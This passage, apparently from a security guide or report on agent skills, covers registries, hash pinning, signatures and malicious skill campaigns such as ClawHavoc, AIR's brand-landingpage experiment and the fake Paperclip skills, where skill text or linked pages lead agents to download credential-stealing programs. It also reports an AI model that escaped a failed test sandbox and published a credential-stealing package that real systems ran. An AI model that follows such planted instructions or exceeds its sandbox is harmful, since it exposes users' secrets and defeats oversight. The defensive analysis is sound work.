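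OpenAI shut the plugins down in April 2024 after few developers and users had adopted them. Li and colleagues attribute the low adoption to the fact that plugins required programming knowledge and couldn't describe work with many steps. Plugins show that binding declarations are practical when an extension does a few fixed things on someone else's server. That lesson applies less to skills, which became popular partly because an author can describe almost any task in plain English.

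A runtime would also have to determine which skill each action belongs to. This is fairly easy for fill_form.py, because the operating system can restrict that program and anything it starts. It is much harder for instructions, because the text of pdf-processing shares the context window with the user's requests and perhaps two other skills. If the user then asks the agent to email the completed form, the runtime has to determine whether "network: none" still applies. Allowing whatever any active skill permits would bring back much of the gap, while allowing only what all of them permit would block many ordinary tasks.

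Li and colleagues compare their proposal to Android's permissions, but Android's permissions have two advantages. Android keeps each app in its own sandbox, so if a user refuses an app access to the camera, the system can enforce the refusal. A skill's instructions have no such boundary. Android's categories are also easier to understand, since most people know what a camera or a contact list is, while few could say what a Python command might do.

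Android also illustrates the main objection, that authors will ask for too much and users will agree. Early versions showed a list of permissions at installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. Later versions ask about sensitive permissions when the app first needs them. Li and colleagues say that approval fatigue undermined the early system, but give no figures. They also cite research that found many Chrome extensions had more privileges than they needed, even though Chrome requires extensions to declare their permissions.

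Skill authors also have an incentive to request broad permissions, which prevent complaints that the skill doesn't work. Anthropic's own example approves every Python 3 command, which suggests how easily this happens without bad intent. Comparing the declared permissions with what the skill does in a sandboxed test, as OWASP suggests, would expose some unnecessary requests. But the test would miss permissions needed only for unusual tasks, so a registry that removed every permission unused in the test would break some legitimate skills.

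The objection is strongest against a system that depends on users reading a list, but declarations can also work without prompts. A company could refuse every form-filling skill that requests network access, and a registry could send any skill that requests permission to edit CLAUDE.md to a human reviewer. The runtime could silently deny undeclared actions and ask the user only when a skill requests something unusual for its purpose. Then pdf-processing could fill in forms for a year without a prompt, and the user would be much less likely to approve a sudden request to contact an unknown server out of habit.

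## Skills whose content changes after review

A user approves a skill once and may then use it for months. Even a thorough review of pdf-processing covers only what the skill and its outside sources contained at the time. The skill's own files can change later, and so can the packages its scripts install, the web pages the agent has to read to follow its instructions, and any code it downloads.

The usual way to detect a change is a cryptographic hash, a checksum that changes if anyone alters even one character. A reviewer can record the hash of the pdf-processing folder and compare it with a fresh one before each use, but this detects changes only to the folder's contents.

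| What changes | Example | Does the folder's hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | An update adds a sentence to FORMS.md | Yes |
| A package that a script installs | The maintainers of pdfplumber publish a new version | No |
| A web page that the agent reads | The owner of a page listing tax-form field names rewrites it | No |
| Code that the skill downloads | Someone replaces a setup script on a web server | No |

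In the last three cases the folder contains only a name or an address, which stays the same while the content behind it changes.

Hashing the skill's own files is reliable only if it covers every file and is repeated each time the agent loads the skill. Links between folders are easy to overlook. In Claude Code, a skill's folder can be a symbolic link to a folder elsewhere on the disk, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code follows the link and reads the SKILL.md there. A hash of the link alone would not change if someone edited that file.

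The person who changes a skill may not be the author the user decided to trust. AIR, a security company that runs its own marketplace for agent add-ons, published *Plugin4Shell* in September 2026. The paper mentions that attackers hijacked 925 skills already in use by taking over their repositories. AIR puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. Comparing hashes would alert a user to new files after a takeover, but someone would still have to read the files to tell whether they were malicious.

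### The AIR experiment

In June 2026 AIR demonstrated an attack that left the skill's files alone and changed a web page instead. The Hacker News (2026) and AIR's own report describe these steps:

1. AIR wrote brand-landingpage, a skill that promised to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. It told the agent to install Stitch's software development kit (SDK) by following the documentation at an address AIR controlled. At first, that address led to the real Stitch documentation.
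2. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The repository accepted the pull request after a few days, so the new skill benefited from stars that people had given to the whole collection.
3. AIR tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh. All of them marked it safe, since they examined only the submitted files.
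4. AIR ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who installed the skill.
5. Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

The attack required no edit to the brand-landingpage skill, so the folder's hash would not have changed, and pinning the skill to its reviewed version would not have helped.

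In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reconstructed the experiment from the pull request, its review and the skill file, which was still on GitHub that September. The file contains no harmful code. It tells the agent to treat the SDK documentation as the "ground truth", install the SDK if it is missing, and handle the setup without bothering the user.

Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, because it contained the name Stitch but didn't belong to Google. To notice this, a reviewer would have had to know or look up the real address. An approval prompt showing the address would probably not have helped many of the people the advertisement targeted.

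AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The company based this count on the email addresses its script sent back. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure and that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. GitHub records can show that the repository accepted the skill, but not how many agents ran the script.

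AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, but the script only sent an email address. A hostile script could have done much more, though how much would have depended on each user's runtime and sandbox. Still, good evidence supports the method, which would be a serious problem even if the true number were a tenth of AIR's figure.

### How common outside content is

Many skills depend on something outside their folder. PromptArmor, a company that studies AI security threats, analysed 1,046,413 skills from leading marketplaces and found that 545,555 of them (52.1%) used an external package or web address. Web addresses appeared in 522,456 skills and imported packages in 133,074, so about 110,000 skills must have used both.

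These figures show that a company can't simply ban every skill with an outside connection, because it would lose about half of those available. But they don't measure how many skills could be attacked in the way AIR demonstrated. Probably far fewer skills tell an agent to obey an outside page. An address may belong to a service that the skill sends data to, for example, and the agent may have no reason to follow instructions from it.

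### Packages that a script installs

*Agent Skills Threat Model*, by the security company SafeDep, shows how an attacker could exploit a package (a published code library such as pdfplumber). In its example, a skill called helpful-formatter tells the agent to tidy code files by running a short script. A comment at the top of the script lists a required package, halo4, which the attacker controls.

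The agent starts the script with uv, a tool for running Python programs. uv reads the comment, creates a temporary environment, downloads the latest version of halo4 and runs the script. halo4 is harmless on the day of the review, but the attacker can publish a harmful version a month later. uv will install that version when the agent next uses the skill, even though nobody has edited the skill's folder.

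SafeDep's example explains how an attack would work, but it contains no harmful version and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. The model has little chance to refuse, though, because uv installs the package without putting its code in the context window.

An honest author can create the same weakness by accident. If fill_form.py used this method, its opening comment might be:

```
# /// script
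# dependencies = ["pdfplumber"]
# ///
```

The comment doesn't specify a version of pdfplumber, so the user relies on every future release as well as the current one. An attacker who stole a pdfplumber maintainer's password could reach the skill's users without contacting its author.

Some skills also choose packages for the user's own project. SentinelOne, another security company, warns that marketplace skills for managing dependencies often give users very little information about where the code comes from. A package such a skill adds becomes part of the project, so it remains after the user deletes the skill.

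*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion, reported by the security company Mandiant, in which an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. The package stole access tokens and source code, and the attacker then spread a worm through roughly 100 of the victim company's internal repositories. This attack began with a hijacked session, but a skill could recommend a poisoned package just as easily.

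### Package names invented by models

Language models sometimes invent package names that sound right but don't exist. If an author uses a model to write a skill and doesn't test every command, an invented name can end up in the published instructions. Other authors may then copy it into their own skills.

If a skill's install command names a package that doesn't exist, the command at first just fails. But anyone can register an unused name in a public package registry, and if an attacker does, the same command starts running the attacker's code. The skill's original author may be honest, and the skill's hash stays the same.

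SafeDep lists invented package names among its threats and cites research by the security company Aikido on skills that spread invented npx commands. npx can download a JavaScript package and run it in one step, so a wrong name is especially dangerous. Pinning a version doesn't help with a package that has never existed. The author or reviewer has to check that each package exists and is the one the skill needs.

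An incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows how quickly a newly registered name can cause harm. According to Trent, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package during a cybersecurity test. The test's isolation had failed, but the model proceeded as if it were still in a simulation. It wrote a credential-stealing package with that name and published it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

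The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which may well have been examining new packages automatically, so the number doesn't measure how many ordinary users would install such a package. The incident didn't involve a skill, but it shows that an attacker may be able to run code on someone else's computer very soon after registering a name.

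Attackers may also be reserving names by publishing empty packages, which contain no harmful code for a scanner to find. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the security company Zenity found hundreds of empty packages that seemed ready for future attacks.

### Pinning and lockfiles

Pinning limits these changes by fixing a package to one exact version. In fill_form.py, the author could write:

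```
# /// script
# dependencies = ["pdfplumber==0.11.4"]
# ///
```

A new release of pdfplumber now reaches the user only if someone edits this line, which changes the hash of the skill folder. But pdfplumber depends on other packages, including Pillow, an image library. Pinning pdfplumber alone may still let the installer choose a newer version of Pillow.

A lockfile deals with this by listing the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. It usually records a hash for each download. The installer hashes the file it receives and stops if the two hashes don't match. If the author keeps the lockfile in the skill folder and the script installs only what the lockfile lists, the folder's hash indirectly covers those packages.

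Authors can treat downloaded code in much the same way, either by putting a copy in the folder or by storing its expected hash and having the skill run only code that matches.

Web pages are harder to pin because their owners often have good reasons to update them. The pdf-processing skill could include a copy of a list of tax-form field names in `references/`, where the folder's hash would cover it. The copy would be safe from later tampering but might be wrong after the tax office changed its form. Outdated documentation would be an even bigger problem in a skill for a fast-changing tool such as Stitch.

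SafeDep recommends pinning package versions, but notes that skill authors can omit them and that a malicious author would. Users therefore have to require pinning themselves. For example, a company could reject any skill whose scripts install packages without a lockfile.

Pinning also preserves any flaws in the chosen version. If pdfplumber 0.11.4 turned out to have a security flaw, everyone who had pinned it would keep the flaw until they updated. A matching hash shows that the code hasn't changed since it was reviewed, which is useful only if the review was sound.

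### Approval tied to a hash

A runtime could use the folder's hash to limit how long an approval lasts:

1. A reviewer examines pdf-processing, and the runtime records the folder's hash with the approval.
2. Before the agent loads the skill, the runtime calculates the hash again.
3. If the values match, the agent can use the skill.
4. If they differ, the runtime blocks the skill until someone reviews the changes.

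Checking a skill's files against hashes recorded at approval would address Li and colleagues' objection that an approval given at installation remains in force after the content changes. The hashes must be stored where the skill's author can't edit them. If they were in SKILL.md, an attacker who changed the skill's files could change the hashes too.

The check has to cover scripts and reference files as well as SKILL.md, and run on the copy the agent will load. It would have stopped a harmful update to pdf-processing's own files, but not the AIR attack. For full coverage, the reviewer also has to reject unpinned packages and skills that take instructions from outside pages.

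### Plugin4Shell

Skills can also arrive inside plugins, which users install from marketplaces. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard for packaging skills and tool servers together. GitHub published it in August 2026 with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel.

A marketplace can pin each plugin to a Git commit, which is identified by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents. The marketplace can therefore review one commit, list its hash and expect users to receive exactly that code.

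On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't verify that they had received it.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains how the substitution worked. A branch in Git is a named line of development, and an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned hash. If the attacker also made it the repository's default branch, the agent's request for the hash returned the branch instead. The agent then installed the attacker's code while the pin still appeared to be in force. Gemini CLI looked up the code slightly differently, but a branch with another special name had the same effect.

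The missing step was to check which commit Git had actually supplied and compare its hash with the pinned one. The next table shows the status of the fixes on 27 September 2026, when Digital Matters checked the companies' pages.

| Product | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
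| GitHub Copilot | None reported | The changelog showed no such check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it had deprecated the product and would not patch it |

AIR had found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of them, and no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a known flaw. OpenAI's changelog entry is the best public evidence from a vendor that the check had been missing.

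AIR calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. This is plausible for plugins that are already installed, because Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. But the attacker must first control the plugin's repository, either by owning it or by taking over an account.

AIR says a marketplace could block the version of the attack that uses a hash-like branch name by accepting only Git hosts that forbid such names, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins hosted on GitHub were so probably safe from that version, but not from the one that worked on Gemini CLI. AIR claims in its headline that the flaw affected millions of agents, but this seems to describe how many people use the four products, not how many an attacker reached.

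The flaw was still serious, because a careful organisation could review a plugin, pin the approved commit and receive different code anyway. Marketplaces could do little about this on their own, since the agent on the user's computer failed to check. Anyone using pinned plugins in Claude Code or Codex should have the fixed version or a later one.

### Edits during a Claude Code session

A skill can change while someone is using it. Anthropic says Claude Code watches the folders containing personal and project skills, and the skill folders in directories added with `--add-dir`. If anyone adds, edits or removes a skill there, Claude Code normally picks up the change in the current session.

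This lets authors revise an instruction and test it immediately, but it also means that a review at the start of the session may soon be out of date. Suppose a user checks pdf-processing in the morning and then downloads a colleague's latest changes to the shared project. If those changes include a new SKILL.md, Claude Code can use it that afternoon. Anthropic's description of the feature doesn't mention a prompt asking the user to approve the new text.

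Live detection covers only the text of SKILL.md. If a skill folder is also a plugin, changes to its hooks or tool-server settings take effect only after the user types `/reload-plugins`. The agent reads or runs scripts and reference files from disk when it needs them, so an edited fill_form.py would take effect the next time the agent ran it, without live detection.

A hash check at the start of a session would miss any edits made later in that session. To catch them, the runtime would have to check SKILL.md whenever it loaded the skill and check the other files again just before using them.

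Claude itself makes some legitimate edits. For example, it corrects the project skill that `/verify` creates if a command in it fails. Before version 2.1.205, Claude also added anything it learned during a run, and these frequent edits caused conflicts when several people worked on the same project. With hash-bound approval, each edit would also have required a new review. Claude now changes the file only when its instructions misdirected a run, so hash-bound approval would be much more manageable.

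### The cost of approving every update

If someone has 40 skills that each change once a month, approving every update would mean 40 reviews a month, or about two each working day. Updates to locked packages would add more. So many reviews can cause approval fatigue, which SafeDep names as one of the conditions malicious scripts can exploit.

Delaying updates is also risky, because some of them fix security problems. With Plugin4Shell, for example, Claude Code users needed a new version of the runtime to make their pins work. The release notes for version 2.1.179 didn't mention the fix, so someone who read them would have seen no urgent reason to update.

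Showing reviewers only the differences from the approved version would save a lot of time. A reviewer who has already read a 400-line SKILL.md may need to examine just two new lines. Changes to a skill's text need review as well as changes to its scripts, even though a software team might approve documentation changes automatically. Replacing one web address in SKILL.md could be enough to send the agent to an attacker's instructions.

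Companies can reduce the work of reviewing updates by having one person or team review each update for everyone. The Hacker News recommends getting new skills through a single source that the organisation controls and checking them again whenever something changes. For a company with 500 employees who use the same 40 skills, central review replaces up to 20,000 individual approvals a month with 40 proper reviews.

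People without a security team can reduce the work of reviewing skills by keeping fewer of them and choosing ones that rarely need to change. A version of pdf-processing with locked packages and no outside instructions might need a new review only when its author fixed a problem or added a feature. A skill that follows instructions from a constantly updated website would need checking much more often, and the page could change without a new version of the skill to alert the user.

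## Public registries and the malicious skills found in them

Someone looking for a PDF skill will probably find several with similar names. They may come from an open registry such as ClawHub or skills.sh, a plain Git repository, or a directory run by a software company. These sources differ in who can publish a skill and what checks, if any, it goes through beforehand.

### How a skill reaches its users

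ClawHub is the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. According to OpenClaw's *docs* from early 2026, anyone can upload a skill from a GitHub account that is at least one week old. ClawHub's user-written *Skill Publish Guide* still gave this rule in June 2026. The rule slows down people who create accounts in bulk, but it doesn't verify their identities.

Since February 2026, ClawHub has sent every upload to VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. ClawHub automatically approves skills marked as safe and shows warnings on suspicious ones (Verma, 2026, *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*). It also hides any skill that more than three users report, and moderators then decide whether to restore it, delete it or ban its publisher.

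ClawHub's content rules, OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, cover what a skill does, what its publisher asks users to run and how the publisher presents it. However, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page, ClawHub accepts security advisories only for flaws in the registry itself. Someone who finds an accidental flaw in a published skill has to report it to the publisher, so other users may never hear about it.

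Vercel, a web hosting company, runs the skills.sh registry. It lists skills stored in their authors' GitHub repositories, where the authors can keep editing them. VPN Central's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh* reports that three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the listings. Vercel shows the results on each skill's page and keeps skills flagged as malicious out of search and leaderboards.

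Authors can also skip the registries and share a Git repository directly. GitHub's *gh-skill-publish* describes a command, still in preview, that checks a skill's header and folder name and publishes the skill as a GitHub release. Like those in skills-ref, these checks concern the skill's format.

| Route | Who can publish | Checks on the skill | What affects ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old | Automatic scan, user reports | Stars and downloads |
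| skills.sh | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | Automatic audits by three companies | Recorded installs |
| Plain Git repository | Anyone | None, or a format check | No ranking |
| Anthropic's partner directory | Companies Anthropic has chosen | Anthropic's own selection | – |

A malicious GitHub repository can spread to public registries and catalogues. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes more than 800 such repositories that posed as skills or tool servers and together appeared over 600 times in these listings. Finding the same skill in several places therefore doesn't mean that several people have checked it.

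### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first large attack on a skill registry came within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. On 1 February 2026 the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 to a single campaign.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.

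About a third of the campaign's skills were advertised as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, and others as tools for summarising YouTube videos, following share prices or keeping software up to date. Nearly 30 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped its name.

The skills came with long, professional-looking documentation, which Antiy CERT thinks the attackers probably generated with AI. In a section headed "Prerequisites" or "Setup", the attackers told users that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users had to download a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus software couldn't look inside. Mac users had to paste into Terminal a command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and SSH keys, which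 give access to other computers.

A fake Yahoo Finance skill from the campaign led Mac users to install a harmful program that was not in the skill folder. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that no antivirus engine flagged the skill, but 16 flagged the program. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't have helped users who pasted the installation command into an ordinary terminal themselves.

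The other six malicious skills Koi found used different methods. Two were working search tools for Polymarket, a prediction market, with one line of code hidden among hundreds that gave the attacker control of the computer. Three contained instructions for users to install a fake login tool. The last fetched weather reports but also sent away OpenClaw's configuration file, which can hold keys to paid AI services.

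ClawHub's maintainers had removed many of the malicious skills by hand by 3 February. Two days later, Antiy CERT could still access 60 packages from one account, with 14,285 downloads between them. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found that a variant of one removed skill, an imitation of ClawHub's own tool, was active under a new name and had nearly 100 installs.

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added the reporting feature in response to the campaign. It is better suited to single bad skills than to mass uploads. Hiding all 341 skills would take at least 1,364 reports, four for each skill. Each user can have only 20 active reports at a time, so at least 69 people would have to take part. Limiting how much a new account can upload would have been more effective, since two accounts uploaded 90% of the malicious packages that Antiy CERT counted.

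### Why the ClawHavoc counts differ

News reports put the number of malicious skills at 341, 824 or 1,184. The 1,184 figure is older than the 824 figure, so the three are not a single growing total. Snyk also counted malicious skills on ClawHub that week, and *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes how.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it examined | Malicious |
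|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| 3 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Historical copy of ClawHub | 76 |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |
| 16 February | Koi | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 |

Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 packages includes some that ClawHub had already removed, and it may count several versions of the same skill separately. The total includes 677 packages from the account hightower6eu, but VirusTotal had found only 314 skills from that account three days earlier. The 1,184 packages would amount to 30% of the 3,984 skills in Snyk's analysis, which counted each combination of author and skill name once.

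By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in total, including some from outside the ClawHavoc campaign. The number had more than doubled in two weeks, but the registry had nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%.

Snyk's figure is the lowest because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a skill only after a person had confirmed that it was malicious. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Estimates for one registry in roughly the same period run from 1.9% to 17%. Koi's count of 335 is probably the best figure for the size of the original campaign, because Koi published the skills' names and other people could check them.

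### The July campaign on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the next large campaign, in which a more patient attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July 2026 the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai) and copied Paperclip's entire repository into it, including its skills.

The copied skills were harmless when skills.sh recorded their first installs on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The skills reached eighth place on the skills.sh trending list that day.

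The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. An agent would open the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, and several skills led to the guide through references to each other. The guide also listed the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a warning against using the real package.

The downloaded program looked for 127 files on a Mac or Linux computer and 108 on Windows. The files included SSH keys, passwords for cloud services, tokens for publishing software, database logins and settings for AI coding tools. An attacker could use many of these to enter a company's systems or to publish malicious software in a developer's name.

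The attacker also published two packages on PyPI. Security researchers found one in less than two hours and the other within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. Attackers have targeted PyPI for years, and outside researchers watch its new packages closely. Skill registries are newer, and a setup instruction in plain English is harder to recognise as malware than a program that steals passwords.

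Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August, after they had been trending for much of July. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of its report. Zenity Labs warns that copies may remain in other repositories, in catalogues and on users' computers.

### What an installation count measures

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. This was not the number of victims, because the site counts installations rather than people. A developer who installs six skills on two computers adds 12 to the total, and an automated system that sets up a fresh machine for every job could add far more.

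Several of the skills had install counts close to 300,000. Six skills with that many installs would total about 1.8 million, so most users may have installed the whole family together. In that case, the total would reflect around 300,000 separate occasions, and even fewer people.

The count also includes installs from before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. After that date, installing a skill didn't necessarily run the malicious program, because the agent first had to follow the setup guide or start the altered copy of Paperclip.

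Some installs may not have been real. One skill already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the organisation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have seen malicious skills with high download counts, and warn that publishers can inflate these figures. A count can also be too low if people copied the folder from a colleague or another repository.

The number of victims can therefore be higher or lower than the install count. AIR's count in its June experiment came closer to the number of victims because it included only agents that had run AIR's script. A high install count can still attract more victims, even if much of it is false, because users and ranking systems both treat installs as a sign of quality.

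### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of skills that are unsafe range from 0.16% to more than a quarter, mainly because researchers count different things. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and those whose repositories had disappeared, they scanned the remaining 31,132 for 14 risky patterns. A companion study examined how skills behaved and counted only those confirmed as malicious.

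VirusTotal published its latest totals in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). ESET, another security company, ran the largest scan. Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026) reported ESET's findings in July. The ESET figures below come from Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads*.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
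|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Companion study | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious behaviour (157 skills) | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | A critical issue, according to a scanner (534 skills) | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by a person (76 skills) | 1.9% |
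| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted for checking | Malicious (6,637 skills) | 18.5% |
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 | Malicious (over 3,000 skills) | About 0.3% |

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for three things that their scanner can't reliably tell apart: malicious code, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and practices that could cause harm, such as access to more files than a skill needs. A benign pdf-processing skill would count as vulnerable if it installed pdfplumber without specifying an exact version. Skills for security testing had the highest vulnerability rate, 67.4%, partly because attacking computers is their legitimate purpose.

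The gap between 26.1% and 0.16% comes mostly from the definition, not from the scanner's mistakes. In tests against human judgements, 86.7% of the skills the scanner flagged had a problem, and it found 82.5% of the skills that had one. If the test sample was representative, correcting for both errors gives 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 = 27.4%, close to the original 26.1%.

Snyk's results show how easily people confuse skills that have security issues with malicious ones. Besides critical issues, its scanners found issues at other severity levels in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills (36.8%). These include reading outside web pages or having access to a bank account, which some honest skills need to do. But the headline of the first report, from Snyk (2026), called them "1467 malicious payloads", about 19 times as many as its staff had confirmed. The headline also said that 36% of skills contained prompt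 injection, while the later paper gives 2.6% for ClawHub.

People often submit files to VirusTotal that already look suspicious, so its 18.5% is not an estimate for all published skills. Its results are more useful for showing what malicious skills contain. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of the malicious skills, only harmful instructions in plain language, so a study that examined only scripts would have missed most of them. VirusTotal's total also includes some harmless demonstrations, such as a skill that opens the Calculator program.

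Between March and May 2026, the number of malicious skills ESET found rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. But the number of skills it had scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%, though more people may have encountered a malicious skill.

Part of the disagreement also comes from judging a skill without seeing the project around it. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer et al., 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared scanner results with the repositories that contained them. Scanners had marked as many as 46.8% of the skills on one marketplace as malicious, but only 0.52% still looked suspicious in the context of their repositories. For instance, an instruction to upload files to an unfamiliar server looks like theft in SKILL.md alone, but is normal if the repository belongs to the company that runs the server.

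Repository context is a good way to reduce false alarms, but attackers can imitate it. The attacker in the July campaign copied a real project in full, so most of the surrounding files were legitimate.

The evidence suggests that well under 1% of skills in large catalogues are malicious. The rate may have been higher before some skills were removed. Liu and colleagues, for example, had to exclude 7,353 skills whose repositories had gone, and some of those may have been malicious. Even at a rate of 0.16%, a million published skills would include 1,600 malicious ones. People also don't choose skills at random, so a small family of malicious skills that reaches a trending list can affect more people than hundreds that nobody installs.

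### Verified publishers and signatures

A registry could check that the account publishing a Stripe skill belongs to Stripe. This would help against look-alikes such as getpaperclipai, whose owner presumably couldn't have proved a connection to Paperclip. It would help less with skills by independent authors, because a confirmed name isn't enough for users to know whether to trust someone they've never heard of.

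VirusTotal found a skill containing testing guidelines whose header listed snyk-labs as the author. The skill also contained an instruction, written in invisible characters, to open Calculator, a standard harmless demonstration. The author's name is unverified, so Snyk's researchers may have written the skill, or someone else may have used their name.

A digital signature gives stronger evidence. It would work for a skill folder as follows:

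1. The publisher calculates the folder's hash and signs it with a private key that nobody else has.
2. The user's runtime calculates the hash of the folder it received.
3. The runtime uses the publisher's public key to check the signature against that hash.

If the signature check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. A signature shows who published a skill, but not what the skill will do. If the publisher of pdf-processing added a line that sent every form to a stranger and then signed the folder, the signature would still be valid.

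The July campaign showed that a file can be malicious even when its origin is confirmed. The attacker published one of the PyPI packages through OIDC, a system that lets PyPI confirm which GitHub project is publishing. PyPI correctly identified the project, which belonged to the attacker. The project's visible source code was harmless, but it uploaded a different, malicious file.

A signature may also cover only part of what runs. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes TrojanPony, a campaign that AIR reported in November. Since July the attacker had published supposedly improved copies of popular skills. Each contained a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater had a valid signature, but it loaded a malicious library that the attacker had put in the same folder.

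The TrojanPony attacker also used a stolen access token to add the malware to 20 real repositories belonging to one developer. A verified-publisher badge on those repositories would have been accurate, since they did belong to the developer. Signatures could have helped if the developer had kept the signing key separate from the token, because the attacker could not have signed the new files with the token alone.

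Signatures are therefore worth adding to the format, mainly because they would expose tampering and let users block a dishonest publisher everywhere. Someone would still have to judge whether the publisher is honest and careful.

### Curated collections and company directories

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, while rates were elevated across ClawHub. They attribute this to community curation and popularity, but caution that they didn't scan the rest of skills.sh, so the comparison doesn't show that skills.sh as a whole was safer.

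Popularity became a less reliable sign of safety once attackers began to seek it. The fake Paperclip skills were trending in July. In November, AIR found a TrojanPony skill on skills.sh that had passed all three audits. Human selection can also fail. In June, a popular collection accepted AIR's test skill.

A directory of established partners, such as Anthropic's, should contain far fewer impostors, because a company chooses each publisher. But it offers only a small part of what users want, and partners can still make mistakes or have their accounts hijacked.

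The strongest of these options for an organisation is a directory it manages itself, which can hold reviewed copies of skills instead of links to repositories that might change. The directory's staff also know which skills employees have installed, which makes a bad one much easier to remove. However, employees may get skills from other sources if approval is slow.

People without such a directory can at least get a skill from its original author's repository, preferably through a link on the project's own website. ThreatRoundup advises being suspicious of any copy described as "improved" and of any skill that contains a Windows program or library, which a skill for filling in PDF forms, for example, rarely needs.

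### Why removal doesn't reach installed copies

When a registry removes a skill, it stops new downloads from its own site, but anyone who installed the skill earlier still has a copy of the folder, which the runtime reads from disk. The Agent Skills format has no way for a runtime to check whether a skill has been withdrawn, and no field that reliably identifies the registry it came from. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users who had installed the July skills had to remove them by hand.

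Copies on other sites also survive. The account that first published the TrojanPony skills no longer exists, but on 26 November AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware, including 413 forks (copies made by other GitHub accounts). Deleting the original doesn't delete its forks, and a catalogue that lists a fork can make the skill available again under another name.

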